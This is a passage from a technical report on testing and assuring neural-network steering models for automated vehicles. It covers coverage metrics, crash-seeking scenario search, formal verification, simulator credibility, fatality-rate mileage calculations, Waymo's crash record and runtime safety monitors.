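Later work on neural networks in general was more negative about coverage. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) states its finding in its title. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) compared 200 sets of 1,000 images using a more elaborate coverage measure. Sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer images that fooled the network (correlation −0.54). *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) also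 found that coverage was a poor indicator of faults. In driving, *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) tested the perception software of Apollo, a commercial-grade driving system. Maximising neuron coverage did not make Apollo miss more obstacles. It mostly placed the obstacles to the left of the car.

Coverage-guided tests may still find failures that other methods miss. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* that retraining on failures from a gradient-based search, which calculates the input changes that most affect the output, did not fix the failures found by coverage-guided tests. This is a reason to use several search methods, but a high coverage figure should be treated as weak evidence in a safety case.

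*WM-Cov* (2026) measures test coverage by features that people can understand, singly and in pairs. These include road type, the interaction between vehicles and failure type. If the tests include eight of ten listed interactions, an assessor can see which two are missing, but the measure can't reveal an interaction that nobody listed.

### Moving simulated traffic towards a crash

Altered images show how the network reacts at one moment. Testers use closed-loop simulation to find out whether the car leaves its lane or hits something, and they describe each scene by a list of parameters. For a lorry cutting in, these might be its initial distance, its speed, when it changes lane, how sharply it moves, the height of the sun and the amount of rain. Six parameters with ten values each give a million scenes, which would take one computer almost four years to run at two minutes per scene.

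A search algorithm runs a small fraction of these and uses each result to choose what to run next. It might work like this:

1. Run 50 random scenes and record the smallest gap between the car and the lorry in each.
2. Keep the ten scenes with the smallest gaps.
3. Create 50 new scenes by mixing the parameters of those ten and changing them slightly.
4. Repeat until the car crashes or the gaps stop shrinking.

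*From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) reports that most earlier search methods score scenes by how close they come to a collision. The smallest gap found so far might fall from 3 metres to 1.2 and then to 0.3 before the search produces its first collision. For a steering model, testers should also run searches that minimise the distance between the tyres and the lane edge.

Near misses in tests that the car passed are a good place to start looking for failures. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that searches a completed simulation for moments when another road user nearly crossed the car's path. It cuts out a short clip around each moment, swaps the other vehicle for a different model or changes its steering, and reruns the clip. In 34,416 simulations of modular and end-to-end systems, the researchers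 recorded more than 609 failures. Foresee exposed 129% more failures than choosing moments at random and found them about 2.5 times as fast.

Language models can also direct the search. *Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, 2026) uses one model to write scenes for the CARLA simulator and a second to give the first new directions when the search stops making progress. The best result was a "collision hit rate" of 90.79%.

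That figure measures how well the search causes crashes, not how often the car would crash on ordinary roads. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) therefore scores a search on three measures: the share of its simulations that end in a collision, how well these match the most common kinds of failure, and how much of the full range of failures they cover. A search that repeated one crash a thousand times would score perfectly on the first measure but very poorly on the third.

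Some crashes are also unavoidable, so they are not evidence of a fault in the steering model. Foresee can give another vehicle any steering angle the simulator accepts, so it can make a car turn suddenly across the lane two metres ahead, which no driver could avoid. Before counting a collision as a failure of the model, testers need to show that the car under test could have avoided it.

### A search aimed at one model

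*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* builds that check into the search. The researchers, from the University of Stuttgart and Mercedes-Benz, attacked two end-to-end models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, with one hostile vehicle per scene. Their algorithm calculates which small changes to that vehicle's steering and acceleration would bring it closer to the path the model plans. Searching with generated video would have been far too slow, because a 5.4-second clip from six cameras takes 1.4 hours to generate on one graphics processor. They instead used the simplified copy described earlier, which combines the model's own planning component with a small network that takes the positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images.

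To avoid finding the same crash repeatedly, the algorithm sorts attacks by their angle and timing and keeps the closest approach of each kind. Another program then looks for an escape path that begins one second after the attack starts and stays four metres clear of the attacker. The researchers discarded the 15% of attacks that had no such path. For each model, they turned 50 of the remaining scenes into video. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. Attacks on DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, while those on SparseDrive also included head-on approaches and vehicles braking in front.

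NeuroNCAP is a public closed-loop test that places vehicles on a collision course in reconstructions of real scenes. SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of its runs and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. DiffusionDrive collided in 7% of runs with a stationary vehicle, 57% of runs with an oncoming one and 50% of runs with one coming from the side. In about 96% of both models' collisions, the model had detected the other vehicle but still planned a path that led to a crash, so better object detection alone would have prevented few of them.

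A steering model that does well in ordinary traffic can still fail in other conditions. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) tested two end-to-end models, UniAD and VAD, which scored above 0.8 out of 1 in steady traffic but could not cope with hostile vehicles. In one scene, UniAD began to steer away but still crashed.

Reconstruction lets testers start a search from almost any recorded drive. A program turns the video into a three-dimensional scene in which testers can move individual vehicles and view the result from new positions. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) took about an hour to reconstruct each of 53 recorded scenes, then less than three minutes to produce each dangerous variation. It kept 188 of 1,060 attempted variations after selecting for variety and checking quality. *Instant NuRec* (2026) reconstructs a scene in a single pass through a neural network. In 140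 scenes, it ranked five driving models in the same order as a slower method did, but both methods could share errors, so a real car might behave differently from the simulation.

### Proving a limit on the steering

However many scenes a search covers, the next one might still make the steering fail. Formal verification aims to prove that no input in a defined set can do so. For a network f and a camera image x, the standard property is:

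for every image x′ in which no pixel value differs from x by more than δ, |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε

With pixel values between 0 and 1, an engineer might choose δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.5 degrees. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) specifies a property of this kind for a network that finds the centre of a path in images of 112 × 112 pixels. Testing every possible image is infeasible because even a colour image of 84 × 28 pixels contains 7,056 numbers, and allowing only two values for each gives 2^7056 images.

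Bound propagation calculates a range for each neuron instead. Suppose an input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron computes 2x − 1 and replaces negative results with zero. Its output must lie between 0 and 0.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range that the steering cannot leave. The calculated range is never narrower than the true one, but it may be wider, for example because the calculation treats two linked signals as independent. A successful proof is therefore valid, but a failed one does not show that the network will steer badly.

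In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) verified four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. They trained these small networks to imitate a larger one similar to PilotNet, because the calculation takes more computing as networks grow. Neurons and weights are different counts, but a model like Alpamayo-R1, with at least half a billion weights, is clearly far larger than the networks they verified.

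Pixel distance is also a poor measure of changes in real driving conditions. Nightfall changes most pixels by a large amount, so δ has to be large to include a night image, and the set then also contains many images that no camera could produce. The network may fail on some of those, and the proof would then fail for reasons unrelated to night driving. Cones at roadworks alter relatively few pixels but change where the car should go, so a network proven to keep its steering the same would drive badly there.

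Engineers can choose a more realistic set. In the general form given in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), every input in the set must produce an output with the required properties. Ghalan and colleagues recorded matching simulator images from the same position, one clear and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and blended them:

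x(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), with s between 0 and 1

The set now depends on one number instead of thousands of pixels. The researchers divided its range into 16 parts and calculated how far the steering could move in each. They derived the limit from the lane. A car 2.16 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.67 metres free on each side, and a constant steering error moves it sideways by

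drift = speed² × time² × steering error ÷ (2 × wheelbase)

At 32 km/h, an error of 0.84 degrees held for 1.85 seconds uses up the whole margin. This limit was compared with the average steering change along the route, because brief errors in opposite directions largely cancel.

On a simulated highway, the calculation agreed with the closed-loop result in all six combinations of network and poor-visibility condition. This agreement is weaker evidence because the researchers had chosen the 1.85 seconds using drives on that highway, although a range of other values would have given the same results. They kept the same value for a second road, where the calculation correctly rejected a network trained only in clear conditions but also failed to certify another that had stayed in its lane in fog and at night. The calculation had allowed the fog to change strength from one point on the road to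 the next, which never happened in the drives.

Ghalan and colleagues also report possible failures between the tested conditions. For the network trained only in clear conditions, full-strength fog on the second road produced 69% of the permitted steering change, while fog at 41% strength produced 101%. They suggest that this explains why the car left its lane, but the car was driving in full-strength fog, so the weaker fog can't have been the cause. They have not yet driven the car in the intermediate conditions. A blend also only approximates thin fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones.

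The certificate also covers only how far low sun moves the steering from its value in clear conditions, not errors the network already makes on a clear day. One certified network used the entire 0.67-metre margin when it drove in low sun. A manufacturer could use such a certificate for a small backup network or one narrow disturbance, but search is still the practical method for current end-to-end models.

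Deliberate interference needs separate tests. Physical patterns placed in a scene can mislead driving networks, and *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) surveys the research. Unlike a hidden trigger, such a pattern exploits a weakness the network already has, so an attacker does not need access to the training data. Proofs about tiny pixel changes offer little protection, because a physical pattern can change part of the image completely. The manufacturer should have a security team test for such patterns on a closed track, check whether the runtime monitor limits the resulting steering error, and restrict access to the details.

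### From a failure to a repair

A search can produce thousands of failures that share a few causes, so engineers should group them first. Rambo's 4,112 errors in fog, for example, may all come from one weakness. Useful groups combine what happened, such as a late swerve to the left, with the conditions, such as a vehicle cutting in from the right at dusk. The team can then take a typical case from each group and change one feature at a time to find the cause.

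The right repair depends on why the model fails. If it doesn't detect the other vehicle, it may need better images or labels. In the Stuttgart study the model nearly always detected the vehicle, so the researchers left perception unchanged and retrained only the planning component. They mixed the 50 generated scenes with ordinary driving and used the escape paths as the correct answers. Theocharous and colleagues did much the same with 100 generated scenes. The table shows collision rates on NeuroNCAP and the average distance from the human path in ordinary recordings, before and after retraining.

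| Study | Model | Collisions | Distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* | SparseDrive | 28.0% → 12.2% | 0.61 → 0.67 m |
| | DiffusionDrive | 37.5% → 19.2% | 0.57 → 0.58 m |
| Theocharous and colleagues | SparseDrive | 52.7% → 28.2% | 0.61 → 1.09 m |
| | UniAD | 66.7% → 65.2% | 1.27 → 1.25 m |

The two studies report very different starting collision rates for SparseDrive on the same benchmark, so the rates are comparable only within each study. In the second study, SparseDrive did best after two rounds of retraining and then got worse, and the researchers reported the second-round version. Choosing a version by its closed-loop score probably makes the improvement look somewhat larger than it would be on new scenes.

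A model's average results can improve while its results in some situations get worse. UniAD's collision rate with stationary vehicles fell from 33.1% to 23.1%, but its rate with oncoming vehicles rose from 90.2% to 94.0% and its rate with vehicles from the side rose from 76.8% to 78.4%. On the generated scenes, the distance between its path and the escape path three seconds ahead had fallen from 16.8 metres to 2, so it would have looked very successful in an open-loop test. SparseDrive's larger distance from the human path in ordinary driving also needs investigation, and closed-loop tests on uneventful roads would show whether it is a harmless difference in style or a new tendency to swerve.

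A repair for one model may not work for another. *Challenger* (2025) found that hostile manoeuvres discovered with one model often caused others to fail too. But when the Stuttgart researchers retrained DiffusionDrive on scenes aimed at SparseDrive, its collision rate fell only to 30.8%, compared with 19.2% when they retrained it on scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive. A shared library of dangerous scenes would be a useful minimum test, but each manufacturer also has to search for its own model's weaknesses.

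After the team repairs a model, attacks aimed at the old version may miss the new one's weaknesses. The team should therefore rerun every scene the old model passed, test the repair on variations it kept out of training, and then start a new search against the retrained model.

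## How much testing a safety claim needs

A search for failures can show that a steering model crashes in certain scenes, but not how often a car on an ordinary road would meet them. A claim about risk on the road needs that frequency. A manufacturer can estimate it by comparing the steering model with recordings, letting the model drive in a simulator, or counting crashes on real roads.

### Steering error and driving quality

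Comparing the model with recorded human steering is the cheapest of these tests. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) examined whether it predicts good driving. They trained 45 networks with different training data, depths and other settings, then had them steer in the CARLA simulator while a separate program controlled the speed. In an unfamiliar town, among the half of the networks with the lowest errors, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

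Two of the networks had similar average errors on the recordings, but one completed most of its trips while the other crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A large mistake in a turn had little effect on the average error because it was brief.

Changing the test data raised the correlation more than changing the formula did. Adding test images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right raised it to 0.77. These images test how a network steers when the car is no longer pointing along the road, which its own mistakes will cause. With the front camera alone, the best alternative formula reached 0.65. It ignored small errors and counted only how often the network confused left, right and straight on.

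That formula did much worse in a harder test. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, tested it on 82 variants of one driving model over 36 longer routes and found a correlation of 0.22 with driving quality. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later study measured quality by a driving score that also penalises collisions and other infractions. Aich and colleagues proposed a measure that gives more weight to errors where the model is uncertain, which they detect by switching off random parts of the network several times and seeing how much its answer varies. The new measure's correlation was 0.69, which still accounts for less than half of the variation in driving score. It would also give little extra weight to an error that the model makes consistently.

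Newer benchmarks score a planned path by what would happen if the car followed it. NAVSIM takes a four-second plan based on recorded images and calculates whether the car would hit something, leave the road or make too little progress. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies NAVSIM's first version as an open-loop test, because the model plans once and gets no feedback. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test with 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult situation.

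In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published open-loop and closed-loop results. Across seven models, distance from the human path did not predict the closed-loop score on Bench2Drive. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, although the figures they list give about −0.14, and with seven models neither is distinguishable from chance. UniAD had the smallest distance from the human path but the second-lowest score.

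The NAVSIM score did far better, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the Bench2Drive score across eight models. This is encouraging, but eight models is a small sample, and the same model's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between runs. Progress along the route also predicted the Bench2Drive score better (0.83) than avoiding collisions did (0.45), so the overall correlation is weaker evidence about crashes than it appears. One model, SafeDrive, ranked third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but they scored these eight models under rules that report speed separately, so the cause is uncertain.

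NAVSIM's second version adds a test of recovery, which Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe:

1. The model plans four seconds of driving from a real image.
2. It then plans again from artificial images prepared in advance. These show the scene from positions around the place the human driver reached, at half-metre steps up to two metres to each side.
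3. The program scores every plan and gives most weight to the positions closest to where the first plan would have ended.

Across 83 planners, the combined score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the best open-loop method. However, these planners received the true positions of lanes and vehicles instead of camera images. The result supports the scoring method, but doesn't show that a camera-based steering model reacts to the artificial images as it would to real ones.

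### When the test program does the steering

A closed-loop score can also be wrong if the program that runs the test helps the model. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found this in Bench2Drive. Its standard controller calculates three candidate steering angles, including one towards a place on the model's planned path and one towards the next point on the route. It uses the route angle whenever that angle is the smaller of these two or the tracking error is large. In some scenarios, the route angle replaced the model's steering in more than half of all frames.

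The researchers turned this off and reran two well-known models on a ten-route subset. They also corrected the route points, which lay roughly ten times further ahead in the test than in the training data. For comparison, they scored a simple program that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 18 km/h and steers towards the next route point.

| Driving score | Standard controller | Model's own steering | Route points also corrected |
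|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Program without sensors | 48.57 | – | – |

Under the standard controller, UniAD and VAD looked equally good, and neither scored more than five points above a program with no visual input. With its own steering, UniAD completed none of the ten routes successfully. Ten routes are too few for precise scores, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues relied on published Bench2Drive scores, so their comparison may have the same fault.

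The benchmark's comfort score had a different error. It rewarded cars for standing still, and its correlation with time spent stationary was 0.97 across eight models.

An assessor should therefore ask for a record of both the steering the model proposed and the steering the simulated car received. Another component may correct the model's steering during the test if the real car has the same component, but the result is then evidence about the model and that component together. As with open-loop tests, the assessor should also see how a program without camera input scores.

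### When to trust a simulator

A simulated mile is useful evidence only if the car would have behaved much the same way on a real road. The most direct check is to record runs on a test track, recreate them in the simulator and measure the distance between the two paths. Engineers should use runs that nobody used to tune the simulator and include some that went badly, since a simulator may reproduce gentle lane keeping accurately but not a skid.

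Any difference between simulated and real driving has to count against the simulated result. Suppose the safety case allows the car to move up to 40 centimetres from the lane centre, and the largest movement in simulation is 35. If matched simulated and real runs differ by up to 10 centimetres, the real car might move 45, so the simulation does not support the claim.

Realistic camera images matter as much as realistic tyre grip in a simulation. An image that looks realistic to a person may still mislead a network, as PilotNet's distorted lampposts showed. A better check is to give the model a real and a simulated image of the same place and compare the two planned paths. TechWorks' *Guidelines for the creation of a sensor model simulation handbook* (2026) recommends a handbook for each simulated sensor, to demonstrate that the sensor is credible within the particular simulator that uses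 it. TechWorks expects similar documents for every other part of the toolchain, the set of programs that produces the simulation.

Version 0.9 of a virtual testing protocol from Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, allows simulations to assume perfect perception. This is reasonable for checking whether a conventional controller steers in time once it is given an obstacle's position. But an end-to-end model has no separate perception component whose output could be replaced with perfect data, and a test without realistic images could not show whether the model swerves at a gantry's shadow.

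Every toolchain also has conditions it cannot reproduce, such as the glare of low sun on wet tarmac, and the manufacturer needs to state them. The UN rules on automated driving require credible simulation, but the working papers around them show how much is still open:

- A June 2026 proposal to amend the draft GTR, published by UNECE, would require manufacturers to document the scope of each toolchain and identify its limitations.
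- In April, the European Commission proposed an explanation of how authorities choose their own confirmatory tests. According to UNECE, any virtual test would be expected to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.
- The non-binding official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), covers frameworks for simulation credibility.
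- A workshop on replacing physical tests with virtual ones in UN rules left credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins unsettled, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

The last item includes what to do about the 10 centimetres in the example above. Until the regulators agree, each manufacturer can choose its own margin, and each authority has to decide whether to accept it.

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles lists five properties of a credible simulation toolchain: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, provides technical guidance on assessing these properties. In October, ISO (2026) published a scheme for qualifying virtual test environments in both open-loop and closed-loop use. The scheme does not cover validating individual simulation models, so a manufacturer that follows it still needs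 separate evidence for its simulated camera.

A manufacturer can't simply add simulated miles to real ones. If a simulator contains no diagonal gantry shadows, the steering model will never swerve at them in simulation, no matter how many miles it drives.

### Deriving the mileage

Testing on real roads exposes a car to conditions that the simulator leaves out, but fatal crashes are so rare that a manufacturer has to drive an enormous distance to learn much about them. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated this distance in *Driving to Safety* (2016).

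The calculation uses the same formula as for rare events missing from training data. If a car has fatal crashes at an average rate of F per mile, the probability that it drives n miles without one is

e^(−Fn)

To claim with confidence C that the true rate is below F, the manufacturer needs a distance that a car with rate F would complete without a fatal crash with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−Fn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

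n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ F

Kalra and Paddock used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles (440 million km) without a death. This distance is −ln(0.05), or about 3, divided by the American death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it.

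The amount of testing needed depends on the death rate for human drivers, which NHTSA estimated at 1.20 per 100 million miles for 2024 and 1.06 for the first half of 2025.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | F per 100 million miles | Miles without a fatal crash |
|---|---|---|
| Below the rate that Kalra and Paddock used | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Below the 2024 rate | 1.20 | 250 million |
| Below the rate for early 2025 | 1.06 | 283 million |
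| One-tenth of the rate for early 2025 | 0.106 | 2.83 billion |

The safer human drivers are, the more miles the car must drive to show that it is safer. These distances are slight underestimates because the official rates count deaths, and some crashes kill more than one person. A single fatal crash during the test would raise the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

A claim about steering alone needs even more driving. If the safety case allows steering errors to cause a tenth of the deaths it permits overall, the rate F is ten times smaller and the required mileage n is ten times larger. The miles must also cover the operational design domain in realistic proportions, since 275 million miles on dry motorways would not test steering on wet city streets.

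Manufacturers can test claims about more common events much sooner. To show that a car makes fewer than one unintended lane crossing per 100,000 miles, they have to drive it about 300,000 miles without one. But to turn that into a claim about deaths, they also need to know what share of these crossings end in a fatal crash. The share for human drivers may not apply, because a tired driver who drifts out of lane often notices and steers back, while a network that reacts to a shadow may keep reacting to it.

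### Miles driven by an earlier model

The formula assumes that F stays the same throughout the test, but manufacturers retrain their steering models. Suppose a company drives 275 million miles without a fatal crash, using five versions of its model for 55 million miles each. Taken alone, the current version's 55 million miles support a claim of fewer than 5.4 deaths per 100 million miles, about five times the human rate.

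The earlier miles are still some evidence about the new version, because the versions probably share most of their training data and behaviour. If each old mile counted as half a new one, the company would have the equivalent of 165 million miles and could claim a rate below 1.8. But nobody can measure how much an old mile should count. Retraining can improve a model's average performance but make it worse in some situations, as happened with UniAD, and any update could introduce a fault that appears once in 50 million miles. The company therefore needs a separate argument that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones in the situations that cause serious crashes. The stronger that argument is, the more the old miles should count.

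### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has driven enough miles without a person at the wheel to compare its less severe crashes with those of human drivers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, all at Waymo, published a comparison covering 56.7 million such miles through January 2025 in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They took Waymo's crashes from the reports companies must file with NHTSA, and the human benchmark from crash data for the same types of vehicle and road in the areas where Waymo operated.

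Crashes with any reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury were all significantly rarer for Waymo. The biggest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96% fewer crashes with an injury (interval 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76% to 98%). Waymo was not significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types the researchers compared.

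This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the benchmark drivers. It cannot show whether they also had a lower death rate, because at the 2024 national rate only about 0.7 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles. A car with the average death rate would have about an even chance of driving that far without a death.

Critics have other reasons for caution. Waymo's staff wrote the study using mileage the company supplied. Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, an opinion article by road safety advocate Marco Conner, reports Waymo's claim to be roughly eight to 12 times safer than human drivers and calls for independent verification. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and older cars, so beating it is easier than matching a sober driver in a new car. Matching by area and road type may not remove every difference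 in when and why people drive. One known bias works against Waymo, because people leave many minor crashes unreported while Waymo has to report its own.

Waymo's record doesn't show that another company's steering model is safe, even one with a similar network. Waymo's results come from a whole system, with its own sensors, maps, training data and a separate layer that checks every proposed path, operating on roads the company chose. Another company's model could share the design and still steer by tail lights because of something in its training recordings. Other companies can use, at most, the method and the knowledge that such a crash rate is achievable. Waymo has the same problem as the company with five versions, since it changed its software during those 56.7 million miles and has changed it since.

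### Deciding how safe is safe enough

These results can show that a car is safe only after somebody decides how much risk is acceptable. Regulators and campaigners have proposed three main standards, which require quite different evidence.

The UN and British rules use the standard of a careful and competent driver, which is easiest to apply to one scene at a time. An assessor can use a simulation or a track test to judge whether such a driver would have stayed in the lane or avoided a van, without waiting for millions of miles of driving. The assessor can also use the standard to identify errors that no attentive person would make, such as swerving at a shadow. However, the standard does not set an acceptable failure rate. If a model matches the careful driver in 5,000 scenes and fails badly in one, whether it is acceptable depends on how often that scene occurs.

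"Safer than the average driver" sets a rate that the public can understand. RAND researchers argued in 2017 that allowing automated cars on the road when they are only slightly better than human drivers would save more lives in the long run than waiting for near-perfect ones. Conner objects that human drivers kill about 40,000 people a year in the United States, so this standard accepts the level of harm that regulators should be trying to eliminate. A car can also meet the standard on average while shifting risk from one group to another, for example by protecting its passengers well but hitting more cyclists.

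Conner helped Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation that supports crash victims, develop a stricter rule called "Gain and Guard". According to Streetsblog USA, automated cars must be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across their operational design domains under this rule, and no less safe than them in any single domain.

The second half of the rule matters more than it may seem. Suppose human drivers have one death per 100 million miles in all conditions. A self-driving car has 0.05 deaths over the same distance on the easy 95% of its miles, and 1.05 on the other 5%, which are on motorways in rain. Its average is 0.10, so it is exactly ten times safer overall, but anyone on a motorway in the rain would be safer with a human driver.

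The rule is very hard to verify before deployment. The ten-times requirement alone takes nearly 3 billion miles without a fatal crash. The other requirement takes about 283 million miles in each domain, if the domain's human death rate is about average. If a domain makes up 5% of the driving, reaching that distance in it takes about 5.7 billion miles in total. Conner says early evidence suggests that the rule is achievable, and Waymo's figures for junctions give this some support. They show a 91% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment, which is a factor of 11, but the interval runs from about 4 to 50, so even these figures do not establish a factor of ten.

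Requiring a car to meet the rule before it carries its first passengers would therefore keep almost any car off the road, however safe it was. The rule works better as a target for a company to meet as its fleet grows, measured first by injuries and later by deaths, with the number of cars limited until the evidence is available. Until then, an authority can apply the careful-driver standard scene by scene and require separate results for each part of the operational design domain. The manufacturer has to define those parts before it sees the results. Otherwise, it could merge motorways in rain with motorways in general and report only the average.

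## Independent checks on the steering command while driving

A steering model may plan a dangerous path even after thorough testing. A separate component, called a runtime monitor, can check each path before the car follows it. Recognising a path that leaves the road or hits something is easier than planning a safe one, so engineers can write simpler code for the monitor and verify it separately. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, notes that most published end-to-end models offer better test scores rather than formal guarantees, and that developers can add runtime limits without giving up end-to-end learning.

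The design follows an older one called the Simplex architecture. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is threatened. For a steering model, the rule is:

path driven = the model's path if it passes the checks, otherwise a fallback path

The fallback matters as much as the checks. *AutoAgent0* (2026) points out that rejecting a bad path may not be enough to restore safe progress. If the checks reject a path that would hit a parked van, the car still needs a way around the van or a place to stop.

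### One command through the checks

Take the earlier swerve at a gantry's shadow, in which the model's path moved 0.9 metres to the left in two seconds and crossed the lane line. A monitor might process that path in four steps:

1. **Input check.** A program confirms that the camera images are recent and sharp, and measures how closely they resemble the training images. A sunny motorway looks ordinary, so the images pass.
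2. **Path check.** Another program widens the path to the width of the car and compares it with the lane lines, the road edges and the predicted positions of other road users. The path crosses a line with the indicator off and nothing to avoid, so it fails.
3. **Command limits.** The monitor calculates how hard the path would push the car sideways and how quickly the steering would change. Moving 0.9 metres in two seconds takes a sideways acceleration of about 0.9 m/s², well below the usual limit of 3 m/s², so the command passes.
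4. **Decision.** The monitor accepts the path, corrects it or starts a safe stop. Here it could keep the car on the last path that passed, and stop the car if the model goes on proposing bad ones.

Only the path check catches this swerve, and only if its lane estimate comes from a source that the shadow did not corrupt.

### What a steering limit can do

Sideways acceleration depends on speed v and curvature κ:

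a = v²κ

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers supervised systems, manufacturers specify the maximum sideways acceleration at which the system holds its lane. This maximum may not exceed 3 m/s² for cars and vans, or 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier lorries. The rate at which sideways acceleration changes, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³.

If engineers apply the car limit to every command, the largest curvature allowed at 30 m/s (108 km/h) is 3 ÷ 900, or 0.0033 per metre, which is a bend with a radius of 300 metres. A car with 2.8 metres between its axles needs only about half a degree of front-wheel angle to follow that bend. At 10 m/s the same limit allows a radius as small as 33 metres. The permitted angle therefore has to change with speed, and a monitor with a wrong speed reading would apply the wrong angle limit.

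Suppose the car is on a straight road with 0.9 metres between its tyres and the lane line. A wrong command at the limit takes it across the line in

√(2 × 0.9 ÷ 3) ≈ 0.8 seconds

If the sideways acceleration builds up steadily at 5 m/s³, the car takes about 1.05 seconds to move one metre sideways. *Safety*, a page of the documentation for the driver-assistance system openpilot, gives a similar figure: the system's limits allow one metre of sideways movement after 0.9 seconds of maximum steering.

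A correction has to begin well before the car reaches the line, because the car must lose the sideways speed it has gained. If the monitor can reverse the steering instantly and push back at 3 m/s², the wrong command may last no longer than √(0.9 ÷ 3), or 0.55 seconds. That time has to cover both detecting the error and moving the steering motor. A limit on commands therefore cannot keep a car in its lane by itself, but a path check can, because it examines the path before the car starts to follow it.

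In driver assistance, steering limits have the more modest purpose of giving an attentive person time to react. The older UN rule on steering, reproduced in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), also requires that the driver be able to override lane keeping with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of five kilograms. The 3 m/s² figure was negotiated. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* (2020) would have allowed 4 m/s² up to 60 km/h, falling to 3 m/s² at 80 km/h, except in heavy rain or near freezing. At 4 m/s², the car in the example would cross the line in 0.67 seconds.

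### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

To check a path against other road users, the monitor needs a definition of a dangerous gap. The best-known proposal is Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) sets out RSS by turning five common-sense rules into mathematics. Drivers must not hit someone from behind or cut in recklessly, must give right of way rather than take it, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident when they can do so without causing another.

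For two cars travelling in the same direction, the smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² ÷ 2b_min − v_f² ÷ 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst on both sides. The front car brakes at b_max, while the rear car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at only b_min.

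With a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front one, the safe distance when both travel at 30 m/s is 15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3, or about 39 metres. The formula also applies to lane changes. If the steering model proposes moving into a lane where a car is approaching from behind at 40 m/s, the safe distance is 104 metres, so a monitor would refuse the manoeuvre if the gap were only 60 metres.

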